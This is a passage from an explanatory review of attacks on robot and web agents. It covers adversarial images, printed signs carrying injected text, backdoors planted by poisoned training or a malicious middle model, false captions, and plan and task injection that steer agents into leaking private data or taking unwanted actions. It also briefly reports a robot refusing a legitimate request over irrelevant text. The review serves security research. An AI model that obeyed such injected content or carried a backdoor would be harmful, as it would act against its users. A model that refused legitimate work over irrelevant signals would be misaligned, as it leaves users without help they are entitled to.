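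The researchers compared the model's text and movements with and without this noise. The wording changed a good deal, with an edit distance (how much of one text must change to match the other) of 0.37 to 0.43. The meaning changed less, with a similarity score of 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. Over 3,000 steps, larger changes in the text tended to accompany larger changes in the movement, with a correlation of 0.44. Differences in the text therefore account for about a fifth (0.44 squared) of the variation in how far the movements changed.

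The correlation is consistent with the noise corrupting the text and the text then corrupting the movement, but Trinh and colleagues accept that it does not establish this path. The model also uses the noisy image directly to compute the movement. Some noisy images may disrupt the model more than others, which would change both the text and the movement even if the model ignored its own text.

To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give the model the text it wrote from the noisy image together with the clean image, and then the reverse:

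P(a | r′, O, I)

P(a | r, O′, I)

r′ is the text written from the noisy image O′. If the movement changed as much in the first case as in the original attack, the corrupted text would be enough to cause the change. If it changed as much in the second, the attack would work without corrupting the text. The same two tests would show how much TRAP's success depends on the false reasoning.

### Signs the model can read

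A printed sign is a much simpler way to change a robot's text. It uses ordinary words that a person can also read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs against vision-language models that write high-level commands for vehicles and drones, such as "stop" or "proceed". A conventional controller can then carry out the command, so the attacker wants to change this intermediate text.

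This attacker must be able to put a sign where the camera will see it and to send test images to the same model. The attacker does not need access to the model's inner workings, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its standing instructions. Their method uses a second language model to propose short phrases, then searches for colours that make the sign more effective.

A misleading sign's wording matters more than its appearance. In a test where a drone using GPT-4o had to choose a roof to land on, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time when only the sign's appearance was optimised, 25.5% with good wording in plain colours, and 72.8% with both. Why appearance has such an effect is not yet clear, according to *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, UC Santa Cruz's account of the research.

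The hardware test used a small robotic car with another vehicle standing in its way. GPT-4o wrongly generated a command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. These percentages are for commands the models wrote in response to photographs from the car's camera, not for collisions. UC Santa Cruz reports that the printed signs also overrode the car's navigation as it drove through the halls of an engineering building.

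GPT-4o's written reasons correctly identified the vehicle ahead and stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. The description of the scene was accurate, and the error came in choosing a command based on it. A supervisor reading that text would at least see that the model was relying on a sign. A false box from GraspVLA gives no such clue, because it looks like any other box.

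Both models in these tests date from 2024, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of models. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) included two newer models in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* and used plain paper notes without optimising their appearance. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, then asked each model to plan where a robot arm should put an item, though no arm carried out the plans. Over 5,670 trials, the notes led GPT-4o to produce the attacker's plan 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%.

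When a note misled a model, the model's explanation almost always mentioned it. But models also mentioned notes they rejected, so noticing the text and obeying it are separate steps, and the models differed in both. The corrupted intermediate text was the plan. The explanation cannot have caused the error, because the requested format put it last, after the chosen item, the basket and the sequence of actions.

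Robots can't safely ignore all writing as a general rule, because some signs contain information they need. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from a real robot arm running on GPT-4o. In one, the arm was told to put a toy in a box and did so despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In the other, it refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork.

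### Backdoors that change the reasoning or the plan

A backdoor has to be planted in a model beforehand, unlike patterns and signs, which work on a model that nobody has tampered with. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, consider an attacker who trains a model for driving or household tasks and publishes it online. The model performs well in normal use, so other people have a reason to adopt it.

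The BALD attack corrupts a model's reasoning through poisoned training examples. Each example describes a situation, then gives reasoning that leads to the attacker's decision. In one simulated home, a user asked the agent to wash the dishes. The kitchen triggered the attack, so the agent changed its plan and put a knife on the bed.

An attacker can use several kinds of trigger. A rare phrase worked in 100% of the driving tests, but someone has to insert it into the model's input while the system is running. A physical scene, such as one with a particular object by the road, needs no such access but was less reliable. Its success rate averaged 78% and ranged from 36% to 100% across three models and two driving datasets. The backdoor was also set off by 2% to 42% of scenes that resembled the trigger but lacked a key detail, and these mistakes could lead a user to discover it.

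A third version hides the trigger phrase in a database of past experience that the agent consults. Each stored entry is factually correct, and the attack has no effect until the agent retrieves a poisoned one. On one driving dataset, the agent retrieved a poisoned entry only 35.5% of the time, but when it did, it always made the decision the attacker wanted.

Jiao and colleagues ran all these tests in simulators or on recorded driving data. Their models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2, are now several generations old and worked from written descriptions of scenes. The results show that fine-tuning can plant false reasoning, but they give little indication of how often this would work on a current robot.

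Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a backdoor on real robot arms in *TrojanRobot*. The backdoor doesn't change the robot's own models or their training data. The robot's language model plans the task and passes the names of the relevant objects to a vision model, which finds them in the camera image. The attacker adds another model between these two, which could happen if a company hires an untrustworthy supplier to assemble its robot's software.

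The added model normally passes the names on unchanged, but it edits them when a trigger object, such as a CD on the table, is in view. If it swaps two names, for example, an instruction to put rubbish in a bin becomes one to put the bin in the rubbish. It can also repeat one name, so that the arm has nowhere new to put the object, or substitute a target of the attacker's choice. The vision model still receives the unaltered image but searches it for the wrong thing.

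On a UR3e arm with 18 instructions, the attack succeeded on average 35% of the time when it swapped names, 56% when it repeated a name and 44% when it substituted a target. These three versions used GPT-4o with hidden instructions as the added model and required no training. Another version planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a small model on the attacker's photographs. It averaged 17% and performed poorly on instructions and images unlike those in its training data.

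Average success rates varied widely between vision models. Substituting a target worked in 83% of trials with one model and in none with another. Part of the reason is that the robot was unreliable even without an attack, completing 31% to 89% of its tasks depending on the vision model. In simulators, the same three attacks succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on average. The robot's planner was GPT-4-turbo, so these figures describe an earlier generation of systems.

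A backdoor can control a robot's movements without going through intermediate text. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes one that links an object in view and a phrase in the instruction to a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The backdoor in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also acts on movements. Before training, a program optimises the trigger object's appearance, size and position, which helps a small number of poisoned examples have a lasting effect. Reading the text of a robot with this kind of backdoor might reveal nothing, because the attacker has not trained the text to change.

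More recent work on corrupted reasoning has moved to general vision-language models. *ReShift* (2026) plants a backdoor that redirects the model's chain of thought partway through, when the model appears to reconsider its answer. The attack targets models that answer questions about images, rather than models that control robots, and largely preserves their accuracy on normal inputs.

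## What happens when a caption stands in for the image?

In many agents, a small captioning model describes each image, and a larger model reads the captions and chooses an action. The caption may then be the only information the larger model receives about the image.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the planter with the most plants. The page has three photographs, and the captioning model describes them as "planter with two plants", "planter with three plants" and "wooden planter". If the wooden planter holds six plants, an agent that reads only the captions will buy the one with three. If a seller alters the photograph of the two-plant planter so that its caption mentions eight plants, the agent will buy that one instead. Both times the agent compares the numbers in the captions correctly, but the captions omit or misstate how many plants a planter holds.

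In the notation used earlier, the caption comes from P(r | O) and the action from P(a | r, I). The captioning model usually does not receive the user's request I, so it has no basis for giving the number of plants priority over the wood. If two different photographs have the same caption, the acting model cannot distinguish them.

Captions leave out a lot even when nobody tampers with them. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests whether a model can answer practical questions about an image from a caption alone. With captions from open-source models, scores dropped by more than 40% on the images chosen to represent robot tasks. *Read Before You Use* (2026) started with 245 stored items that each contained enough information to answer a question, then replaced their images with captions. Only 61% of the items were still sufficient with captions by GPT-4o-mini, and 67% with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. Those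 captions served as an agent's memory. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) show that altered images can also corrupt an agent's memory.

Many agents rely less on the caption by also giving the acting model the image. If a caption mentions eight plants but a clear photograph shows two, the model could then go with the photograph, depending on how much weight it gives each.

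### Control over captions

*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, which makes changes to a photograph that people can hardly see, so that a captioning model describes it with a caption taken from a different photograph. In 95.8% of 1,000 photographs, the model wrote the target caption word for word. For example, it described a stop sign as a teddy bear on a bed.

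The method requires access to the captioning model's inner workings. The target captions were all ones that the model had written for other photographs, so the test did not show that an attacker could make it write any caption they chose. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the photographs, the altered versions also led a related captioning model to write similar false captions.

Chen and colleagues also tried attacking only the part of the model that recognises images. The attack always made this part misclassify the photograph when it was used as an ordinary classifier, but the caption included a word related to the false class only 22% to 35% of the time. An error in one component therefore does not always reach the output, even within a single captioning model.

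In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) designed image changes that work on many photographs without further adjustment. The changes cover 7 of the 577 small squares into which the BLIP captioning model divides an image. On photographs not used in the design, BLIP produced the attacker's chosen term 94% to 96% of the time. Parekh needed full access to BLIP, a 2022 model, and did not test other captioning models.

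In both studies, an attack succeeded if the captioning model produced a wrong caption. Neither study connected the model to an agent, so neither could show whether a wrong caption leads to a wrong action.

### From a wrong caption to a wrong action

Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) made that connection in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*. They built on VisualWebArena, which tests web agents on working copies of a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. Their version, VisualWebArena-Adv, has 200 tasks. Each task pairs a user's goal with a different goal for the attacker, and includes a way to check whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

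The attacker is someone like a seller, who can slightly alter one product photograph but cannot edit any text or other listings. Most of the pages contain more than ten images, and the attacker does not know where on the page the photograph will appear. The attacker therefore has to aim for something general, such as making the agent believe that the planter in the photograph holds the most plants. Wu and colleagues call this *illusioning*. They also tested *goal misdirection*, in which the agent drops the user's request and does something unrelated, such as leaving a comment.

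The acting model received a screenshot with numbered elements and a text list of those elements. The list replaced each image with a caption written by LLaVA, a small open model. The researchers had access to LLaVA's inner workings and adjusted a photograph until LLaVA was likely to write the attacker's caption. They did not need access to the acting model, because the agent's software passed the false caption to it.

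With GPT-4V as the acting model, the agent achieved the attacker's illusioning goal in 75% of tasks. Without an attack, it achieved the user's goal in 82%. Wu and colleagues later revised the paper as *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, which reports 67% instead of 75%.

The researchers also designed an attack for agents that have no separate captioning model. It targets the *image encoder*, the component that converts an image into numbers that a language model can process. The encoders of commercial models are secret, so the researchers altered the photograph to mislead several public encoders at once, hoping it would mislead the secret one too. The table gives illusioning success rates from the original paper.

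| Who writes the captions | Target of the attack | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 75% | 56% | 58% | 48% |
| The acting model | LLaVA | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Nobody | Image encoders | 21% | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| The acting model | Image encoders | 43% | 32% | 26% | 34% |

The difference between GPT-4V's 75% risk with the captioning model and 21% without it can't be attributed to the change in design alone, because the two figures also come from different attacks. The attack on LLaVA used full knowledge of its target, while the attack on encoders had to work against a model that the researchers could not inspect. A better attack on encoders might narrow the gap.

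Comparisons within one attack are more informative. The photographs designed for LLaVA almost never worked when the acting model wrote its own captions, so those attacks depended on LLaVA. The photographs designed for encoders worked on GPT-4V 43% of the time when it wrote captions first and 21% of the time when it did not.

GPT-4V may have treated a misperception as fact once it had written it into a caption. But it also captioned each photograph separately, whereas without captions it saw the photograph only as a small part of a crowded screenshot. In another test, the encoder attack worked 29% of the time with the smallest photograph in a screenshot and 55% of the time with the largest. When accurate text about the product appeared nearby, those rates fell to 13% and 38%. Seeing the photograph at a larger size could therefore explain much of the difference between the results with and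 without captions, even if writing the caption had no effect.

Some false captions in the encoder attack did not change the agent's action. Wu and colleagues read the captions that GPT-4V wrote for the altered photographs and found that 58% matched the attacker's description. The agent achieved the attacker's goal in 43% of tasks.

Two features of the test make the rates higher than they would be on an ordinary website. The researchers kept only tasks that their best agent could usually complete, because it could complete just 17% of all VisualWebArena tasks. They also started each task on a page with the altered photograph, so the agent always encountered it. However, the attacker did not need to know the exact request. Once an attack on LLaVA had worked, it worked again with a different request 87% of the time for GPT-4V and 67% for GPT-4o.

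Goal misdirection succeeded less often, in 57% of tasks with GPT-4V and 11% with GPT-4o. In this attack, the false caption contains an instruction, so the agent's own captioning model writes the prompt injection. Wu and colleagues suggest that the attack failed more often with GPT-4o because OpenAI had trained it to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. That training protects less against illusioning, since a caption that overstates the number of plants contains no instruction to ignore.

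The researchers tested two defences, removing the captioning model and having the acting model write its own captions. Removing the captioning model lowered GPT-4V's success on normal tasks from 82% to 60%, but GPT-4o's only from 74% to 73%. The captioning model therefore exposed GPT-4o to a large risk for almost no benefit. Having the acting model write the captions lowered GPT-4V's success only to 77%, but required a separate call to an expensive model for every image on the page.

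Wu and colleagues also recommend comparing the outputs of different components, since it is harder to fool several of them in the same way. They suggest giving low priority to text from components that are easy to fool, but they did not test either idea.

### Why a caption can outweigh the image

GPT-4V had the screenshot throughout the attack on LLaVA, so it could have detected the false caption. When the researchers showed it the altered photographs on their own, it described 95% of them accurately and never gave the attacker's description. But as part of an agent, it usually acted on the false caption.

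Other researchers found similar results in models that were not acting as agents. *Words or Vision* (2025) tested ten vision-language models on images paired with conflicting text and concluded that they had a "blind faith in text". But in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), some models, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, favoured the image even when the question was about the caption.

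Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both results. They gave four open models an image and a passage that supported different answers to a question. For example, the image might show a blue sky while the passage described a grey one. They measured how strongly each model preferred one answer with only the text, with only the image, and with neither. From those measurements they predicted its preference when it had both:

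s = w_T e_T + w_V e_V + π

Here s is the model's preference for the text's answer over the image's, in log-odds, so a positive value means that the model favors the text's answer. The strength of the evidence from the text is e_T and from the image is e_V, which is negative when the image supports its own answer. The weights w_T and w_V describe how much the model generally relies on each source, and π is its preference before it sees either. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, including for combinations of damaged text and blurred images that the researchers had not used to set the weights.

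A model can follow the text even if it gives images more weight. In questions about real-world scenes, for example, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds as much weight as images. But the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, so the text contributed nearly twice as much to the decision (2.88 × 0.675 ≈ 1.94). Across all the models and datasets, text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence. Barua and colleagues attribute this to the text stating the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the image.

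Blurring the image made the models rely even more on the text. This may help explain the results on web pages, where a product photograph is often a small, low-resolution part of a screenshot and its caption is a plain statement. Barua and colleagues did not test agents, so the link to clicks and purchases is an inference. If it holds, an agent that opened a larger version of the photograph before buying would be harder to mislead with a false caption.

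### Tests on newer systems

Wu and colleagues tested acting models from 2023 and 2024. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the caption attack on VisualWebArena's shopping site, steering captions from a model called BLIP-2 towards the attacker's instruction, and found a much lower success rate. The agent clicked on the attacker's product in 8.9% of 540 tasks with one way of presenting the page and 9.3% with another.

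Several differences could account for the drop from 75%. Han and colleagues counted only the exact click the attacker wanted, and only on tasks where the agent would otherwise have chosen another product. Their false captions gave instructions, which worked less well than false descriptions in the original study. The acting model was CogVLM, an old model, so the low rates do not show that newer agents resist the attack.

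Han and colleagues also attacked the same agents by altering the product photograph to target the click instead of the caption. This attack succeeded in about 96% of tasks with either presentation, but designing it required access to the acting model's inner workings, which the original caption attack did not need.

A false text can also have no effect because no later step reads it. Han and colleagues note that a web agent's harness typically keeps only the command from the model's reply, such as a click on element 21, and discards the explanation. A caption does reach the acting model, but the model can still choose the same product it would have chosen without the false caption.

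Recent commercial models can still misdescribe altered images. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that an existing method, M-Attack, made GPT-4o give the attacker's description for 65% of images, Gemini 3 Flash for 42% and GPT-5-mini for 34%. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

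These tests measure descriptions, not actions. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack on a separate captioning model with an agent built on a leading model from 2026. The results for GPT-4o suggest that the attack's success rate against such an agent could be well below 75%.

### Mistakes without an attacker

A text description of a scene can also mislead a planner when nobody has tampered with the image. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied language models that plan household tasks from a written list of the objects in a room and their states. These models turn the user's request into formal goals that other software carries out, such as the book being inside the carton.

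The researchers tested 12 models on 2,574 prompts, set in two simulated environments, in which the list and the request did not match. In some prompts, the request mentioned an extra object not in the room. In others, the researchers removed a necessary object from the list or replaced names with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket". In the most extreme version, they replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so nothing the task needed was present.

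The table shows how often the models' goals mentioned the absent objects (or, for synonyms, the old names) in VirtualHome, the harder environment.

| Model | Extra object in the request | Needed object missing | Objects renamed | Nothing needed is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
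| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |

The commercial models mostly ignored extra objects, but they often planned with objects that were missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its reasoning switched off. When none of the needed objects were present, its error rate was 47.1% without reasoning and 61.9% with it. The models seem to have filled gaps with objects that usually belong to the task. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing from a laundry task, they tended to invent the machine but not the soap.

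Error rates were much lower in the other environment, BEHAVIOR, where requests spell out which object goes where. When none of the needed objects were present, GPT-4o mentioned absent objects 9.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. VirtualHome requests, such as writing an email, leave the planner to work out which objects it needs, so it has more opportunity to invent them.

Deleting an object from the list has the same effect on the planner as a captioning model overlooking it. Nothing in the planner's input shows whether the washing machine is missing from the room or only from the description. *HEAL* counts any mention of the machine as an error, because the list defines what exists in the experiment. If a careless caption had left the machine out of a real laundry room, the same mention could be correct. A planner that follows its list strictly will repeat every omission in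 it, but filling the gaps will sometimes send the robot to look for things that do not exist.

Even when models avoided absent objects, their plans sometimes did not make sense. When the washing machine was missing, one model planned to turn on the shower instead. Another, told to pick up a cat that was not there, planned to pick up some clothes. Chakraborty and colleagues examined the written goals without running them on a robot, so they could not measure how many of these mistakes would have caused harm.

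Adding the image to the list reduced the errors. In a small test with extra objects in the request, Gemma 3 12B mentioned the absent object 36.7% of the time with only an image of the scene, 33.0% with only the list and 24.1% with both. Two other models showed the same pattern. A list is therefore not always worse than an image. However, these lists came from the benchmark, and a captioning model might produce less accurate ones.

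The researchers also let three of the smaller models correct their goals. General advice helped a little, and naming the objects that did not exist helped more. For Qwen 14B, naming them cut mentions of extra objects from 72.7% to 0.3%. But when nothing the task needed was present, the model still mentioned 42.4% of the absent objects right after being told they were absent, down from 70.7% before the feedback.

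## How do altered plans redirect web agents?

A web agent's plan can be wrong even if the agent reads every page correctly. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, and the agent plans to search for one, compare the results and report the best. An attacker then adds steps to find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, use the user's home address to pick the closest, and send that address to another website. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) call this *plan injection*. It changes the agent's plan but leaves the user's request and the web pages as they were.

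### How a web agent stores its plan

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the plan back with each new request. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static plans, which a planner writes once, from dynamic plans, which the agent can revise during the task. In the paper's static agent, a second model receives the original plan and the current state of the browser before each of up to 30 actions. An early edit to the plan would therefore be in the model's input for every later action. The dynamic agent writes a new plan at each step, so an edit might disappear unless the model carries it into the new plan.

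Designers still have a reason to use static plans, which can make an agent succeed more consistently on the tasks it can solve. Of 158 tasks that agents without a plan had always failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5.7% at least once with a static list of subgoals, against 9.5% with dynamic plans. But on the tasks it solved, it succeeded in 53% of runs with the static list, against 39% with dynamic plans.

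Patlan and colleagues tested two agents that store their plans differently. The first, *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024), has a planner that splits the task into steps and hands them one at a time to a browsing agent. The browsing agent starts each step with an empty history and returns a summary of what it did. The planner then checks progress against the plan, adjusts the plan if necessary and hands over the next step. The planner is therefore the part best placed to detect a step that does not belong.

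The other agent, Browser Use, has no separate planner. A single controller chooses each action from the user's goal and a record of past steps. According to Browser Use's *agent settings*, a fast mode skips explicit reasoning and the next-goal note, and uses only the memory.

What is on the screen may also have little influence on whether an agent follows a stored step. AgentScope's *browser use* describes an agent whose model chooses its next tool from its instructions, its memory and the current subtask, without a screenshot.

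### Can the model recognise its own plan?

When the model reads its plan back, it gets only the text and has no separate memory of writing it. If an attacker inserts a step phrased as the agent would have phrased it, nothing in the text distinguishes that step from a genuine one. The model can only judge whether the style and content seem likely.

Style is a poor guide to a text's source because an attacker can copy it. Ye and colleagues fooled several OpenAI models with forged reasoning. They also trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal state, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. In one conversation, the classifiers gave text written like reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning when it was labeled correctly, 83% with no labels, and 85% when it was labeled as the user's.

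In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer open models. They hid a malicious request in a document that the agent had to summarise. When the text imitated the model's own reasoning, MiniMax-M2.5 completed the attacker's task in up to 50% of runs and GLM-5.2 in up to 16%. The same request failed in all 400 runs when it was written as if it came from a user.

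Models also rarely detect when someone changes text they wrote themselves. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing their answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the affected replies stated that a word had changed. Replies that commented on the odd word typically explained it as a typo, the model's own joke or the user's mistake.

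Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better when researchers asked it directly. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 55–68%, where 50% is chance. None of these experiments used stored plans, but a plan step is usually short and impersonal, so it probably offers fewer clues than a paragraph of reasoning.

### Editing the stored plan

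An attack that works through the plan has to change the plan and then get the agent to act on the change:

P(success) = P(plan changes) × P(agent reaches the attacker's goal | plan changes)

An attacker with write access can alter an agent's plan directly, but a malicious web page has to get the agent to alter the plan and then act on it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) measures these two stages separately for OpenClaw, an agent that keeps persistent files in a workspace. The researchers first test whether an attack gets the agent to alter one of these files. In other runs, they put the malicious content in the file themselves and test whether the agent acts on it.

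Patlan and colleagues measured only the second factor. Their attacker could add text to Agent-E's plan or to Browser Use's stored history, but could not change the user's instruction, the web pages, the system instructions or the code. GPT-4o ran Browser Use's controller and Agent-E's planner, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the browsing.

Researchers compared three strategies for altering a web agent's plan. The first adds a step that is unrelated to the user's task and states what the attacker wants. The second adds a step that ties the attacker's request to the topic of the task. The third adds a chain of intermediate steps that leads from the user's goal to the attacker's, with each step seeming to follow from the one before.

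Their first benchmark tested Agent-E on four kinds of attack, with 15 tasks for each kind and five runs per task. The table shows success rates for three of the four kinds.

| Attacker's goal | Unrelated step | Related step | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer to a factual question | 0% | 18.7% | not tested |
| A chosen answer to a question of opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | not tested |
| Sending private data to the attacker | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

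In the fourth kind, the attacker wanted the agent to advertise a product, and a related step succeeded 78.7% of the time.

Attacks on facts and attacks on opinions both only require the agent to give a particular answer, so the difference in their results is informative. Patlan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that no facts could rule out an opinion. Agent-E even named a pop song as the most influential technology product.

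A false claim about which country has the largest population conflicts with what GPT-4o learned in training and with what the agent finds online. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model having already learned the answer. Agents could be easier to mislead on questions with obscure answers than these results suggest, but the benchmark did not separate easy facts from obscure ones.

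For private data, only related plans had any success. The further gain of 17.7 percentage points from adding a chain is less certain. A rate of 35.6% cannot come from 75 runs, but it matches 16 out of 45, and with so few runs a gap of that size could be partly due to chance.

A second benchmark supports the finding. It used 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a collection of tasks on real websites, and the attacker always tried to obtain the user's name, date of birth and address. A language model wrote each injection to fit the task and the agent's progress. Against Browser Use, unrelated steps succeeded 19% of the time, related steps 31% and chains 63%. Against Agent-E, related steps succeeded 20.6% of the time and chains 46%.

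Patlan and colleagues attribute Agent-E's lower rates to its planner, which can reject steps that do not fit the user's request. A chain weakens this check because every step appears to fit. The two agents also differ in other ways, including which stored text the attacker edited, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the planner's review.

The researchers also measured how close in meaning the injections were to the user's task and to the attacker's goal. Chains stayed fairly close to both, which fits the researchers' explanation. However, the measurement covered only about nine tasks and cannot show that closeness caused the success.

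### Comparison with prompt injection

On the WebVoyager tasks, Patlan and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection through the web content the agent retrieved. Without defences, prompt injection and plan injection each succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents.

The researchers then added a safety warning to the system instructions and put markers around web content to identify it as data. On Agent-E, these defences made prompt injection succeed far less often, even when every retrieval contained malicious instructions. A single plan injection still succeeded 46% of the time.

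This does not show that a false plan is inherently more persuasive than a false web page, because one of the two defences, the markers, warned the agent about web content but not about its plan. Plan injection also requires write access to the agent's storage, which few people have, whereas anyone can post a comment on many websites.

### When a web page changes the plan

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only post content such as comments or advertisements. They built a travel website with a comment section, posted malicious comments there and gave four agents harmless tasks, such as summarising the page. The agents were Browser Use, Do Browser, OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator.

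The comments presented the attacker's request as a helpful part of the user's task. According to the researchers, the model accepts the comment as legitimate guidance and updates its plan, which the agent then carries out with all the access the user has given it. They demonstrated harms including taking local files, posting in the user's name, trapping the agent in an endless loop and returning a false summary. In one demonstration, Do Browser joined a video call with the user's camera on and, in its written reasoning, justified the call as a way to get a better summary.

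That reasoning is evidence that the page had changed what the agent intended to do. However, Shapira and colleagues did not compare the agent's plans before and after it read the comments, so their success rates measure the whole attack, not how often the page changed the plan.

The tests on Browser Use ran 20 trials for each combination of harm and model, with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks disrupted the task or sent the agent to another website in 90–100% of trials, and took files or posted on social media in 80–100%. With only 20 trials, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%. The researchers controlled the website and sometimes adjusted their wording to suit a model, so an untested comment on an ordinary site would probably succeed less often.

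Open-ended requests made the agents easier to redirect. Operator usually asked for confirmation before posting a comment, but when the user told it to handle a summary from start to finish while they were away, it posted an embarrassing comment without asking. An open-ended request leaves the agent to decide which steps belong to the task, so little in the request rules out the attacker's addition. The same is true of a question of opinion, which leaves the agent to decide what counts as a good answer.

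Operator's safeguards made the most harmful actions much harder to trigger, but the researchers could still redirect the agent to another website or make it summarise the wrong subject.

False information can also distort a plan before any browsing begins. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) examines systems in which a planner assigns work to other agents based on descriptions of their abilities. In one attack using false descriptions, the planner largely stopped using the web agent, and the task completion rate fell from 84.31% to 37.25%. This drop measures damage to the user's task, not success at a task chosen by the attacker.

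### Attacks spread over many steps

An attacker can also deliver a chain one piece at a time, without access to the stored plan. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack, called *task injection*. The attacker controls some of what the agent's tools return, such as emails or web pages. The first piece makes a harmless-looking extra step, such as searching an inbox, seem necessary for the user's task. What the agent finds there then leads it towards the harmful action.

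The researchers compared this with a single message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | Single message | Spread over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

In the longer attack, another model also rewrote the malicious material after seeing the target agent's actions and reasoning, while the single message stayed fixed. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both spreading the attack out and adapting it. In separate tests, allowing more steps raised success more than allowing more rewrites, which suggests that spreading the attack out matters. But few outside attackers could read a victim's reasoning as this model did.

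GPT-5.1 resisted almost all the single-message attacks but not the longer ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both.

Repeating the user's request in every round gave little protection. It lowered the attack success rate from 79.9% to 66.7% against GPT-4o, and only from 21.5% to 20.8% against GPT-5.1. This may be because the extra steps appear to serve that request. A classifier that checked tool outputs for malicious instructions worked much better, cutting the two rates to 12.7% and 2.8%. It checked only those outputs, so it would not inspect a step that an attacker had written directly into the plan.

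Longer tasks also give an attacker more chances to hide a detour. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) put three pieces of text along an agent's route through a website. The second presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must finish before it can continue the user's task. The attacker knows the general kind of task but not the user's exact request.

On the longest tasks, the three-part attack got an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus to complete the attacker's goal 66.67% of the time when that goal was on GitLab and 77.78% when it was on Reddit. An older attack that used a single text and knew the user's exact request reached 58.33% on the same GitLab tasks, which is only modestly lower.

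The attack's clearer advantage was concealment. The agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 47.62% of runs, compared with 17.46% for the best earlier attack. In those runs, a user who checked only the final result would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### Where products keep plans

Whether an attacker could realistically change a plan depends on where it is stored. Agent-E keeps a plan for only one session, so an attacker would have to change it while the agent was working. Some products store plans in ordinary files, which last longer and are easier to reach.

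Strawberry is a web browser with a built-in agent. Its *plans and todos* explains that each chat session has a plan file, which the agent edits with its normal file tools. The software reads the file again after every successful edit and shows the current plan in the chat. Users can tell the agent to wait for their approval before it starts, but approving the first version does not guarantee that later versions will be safe.

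Agents for other kinds of work use similar files. Anima's *Agent memory* describes an app-building agent that users can steer by editing its to-do list. Docker lets an agent export its plan to a file, edit the file and save the result as the next version of the plan.

Any program with permission to write to these files, including the agent itself, can change the plan. If a malicious page caused an agent to edit its own plan file, the attacker would make a lasting change without direct access to the file. The design makes this attack possible, but no one has demonstrated it on these products.

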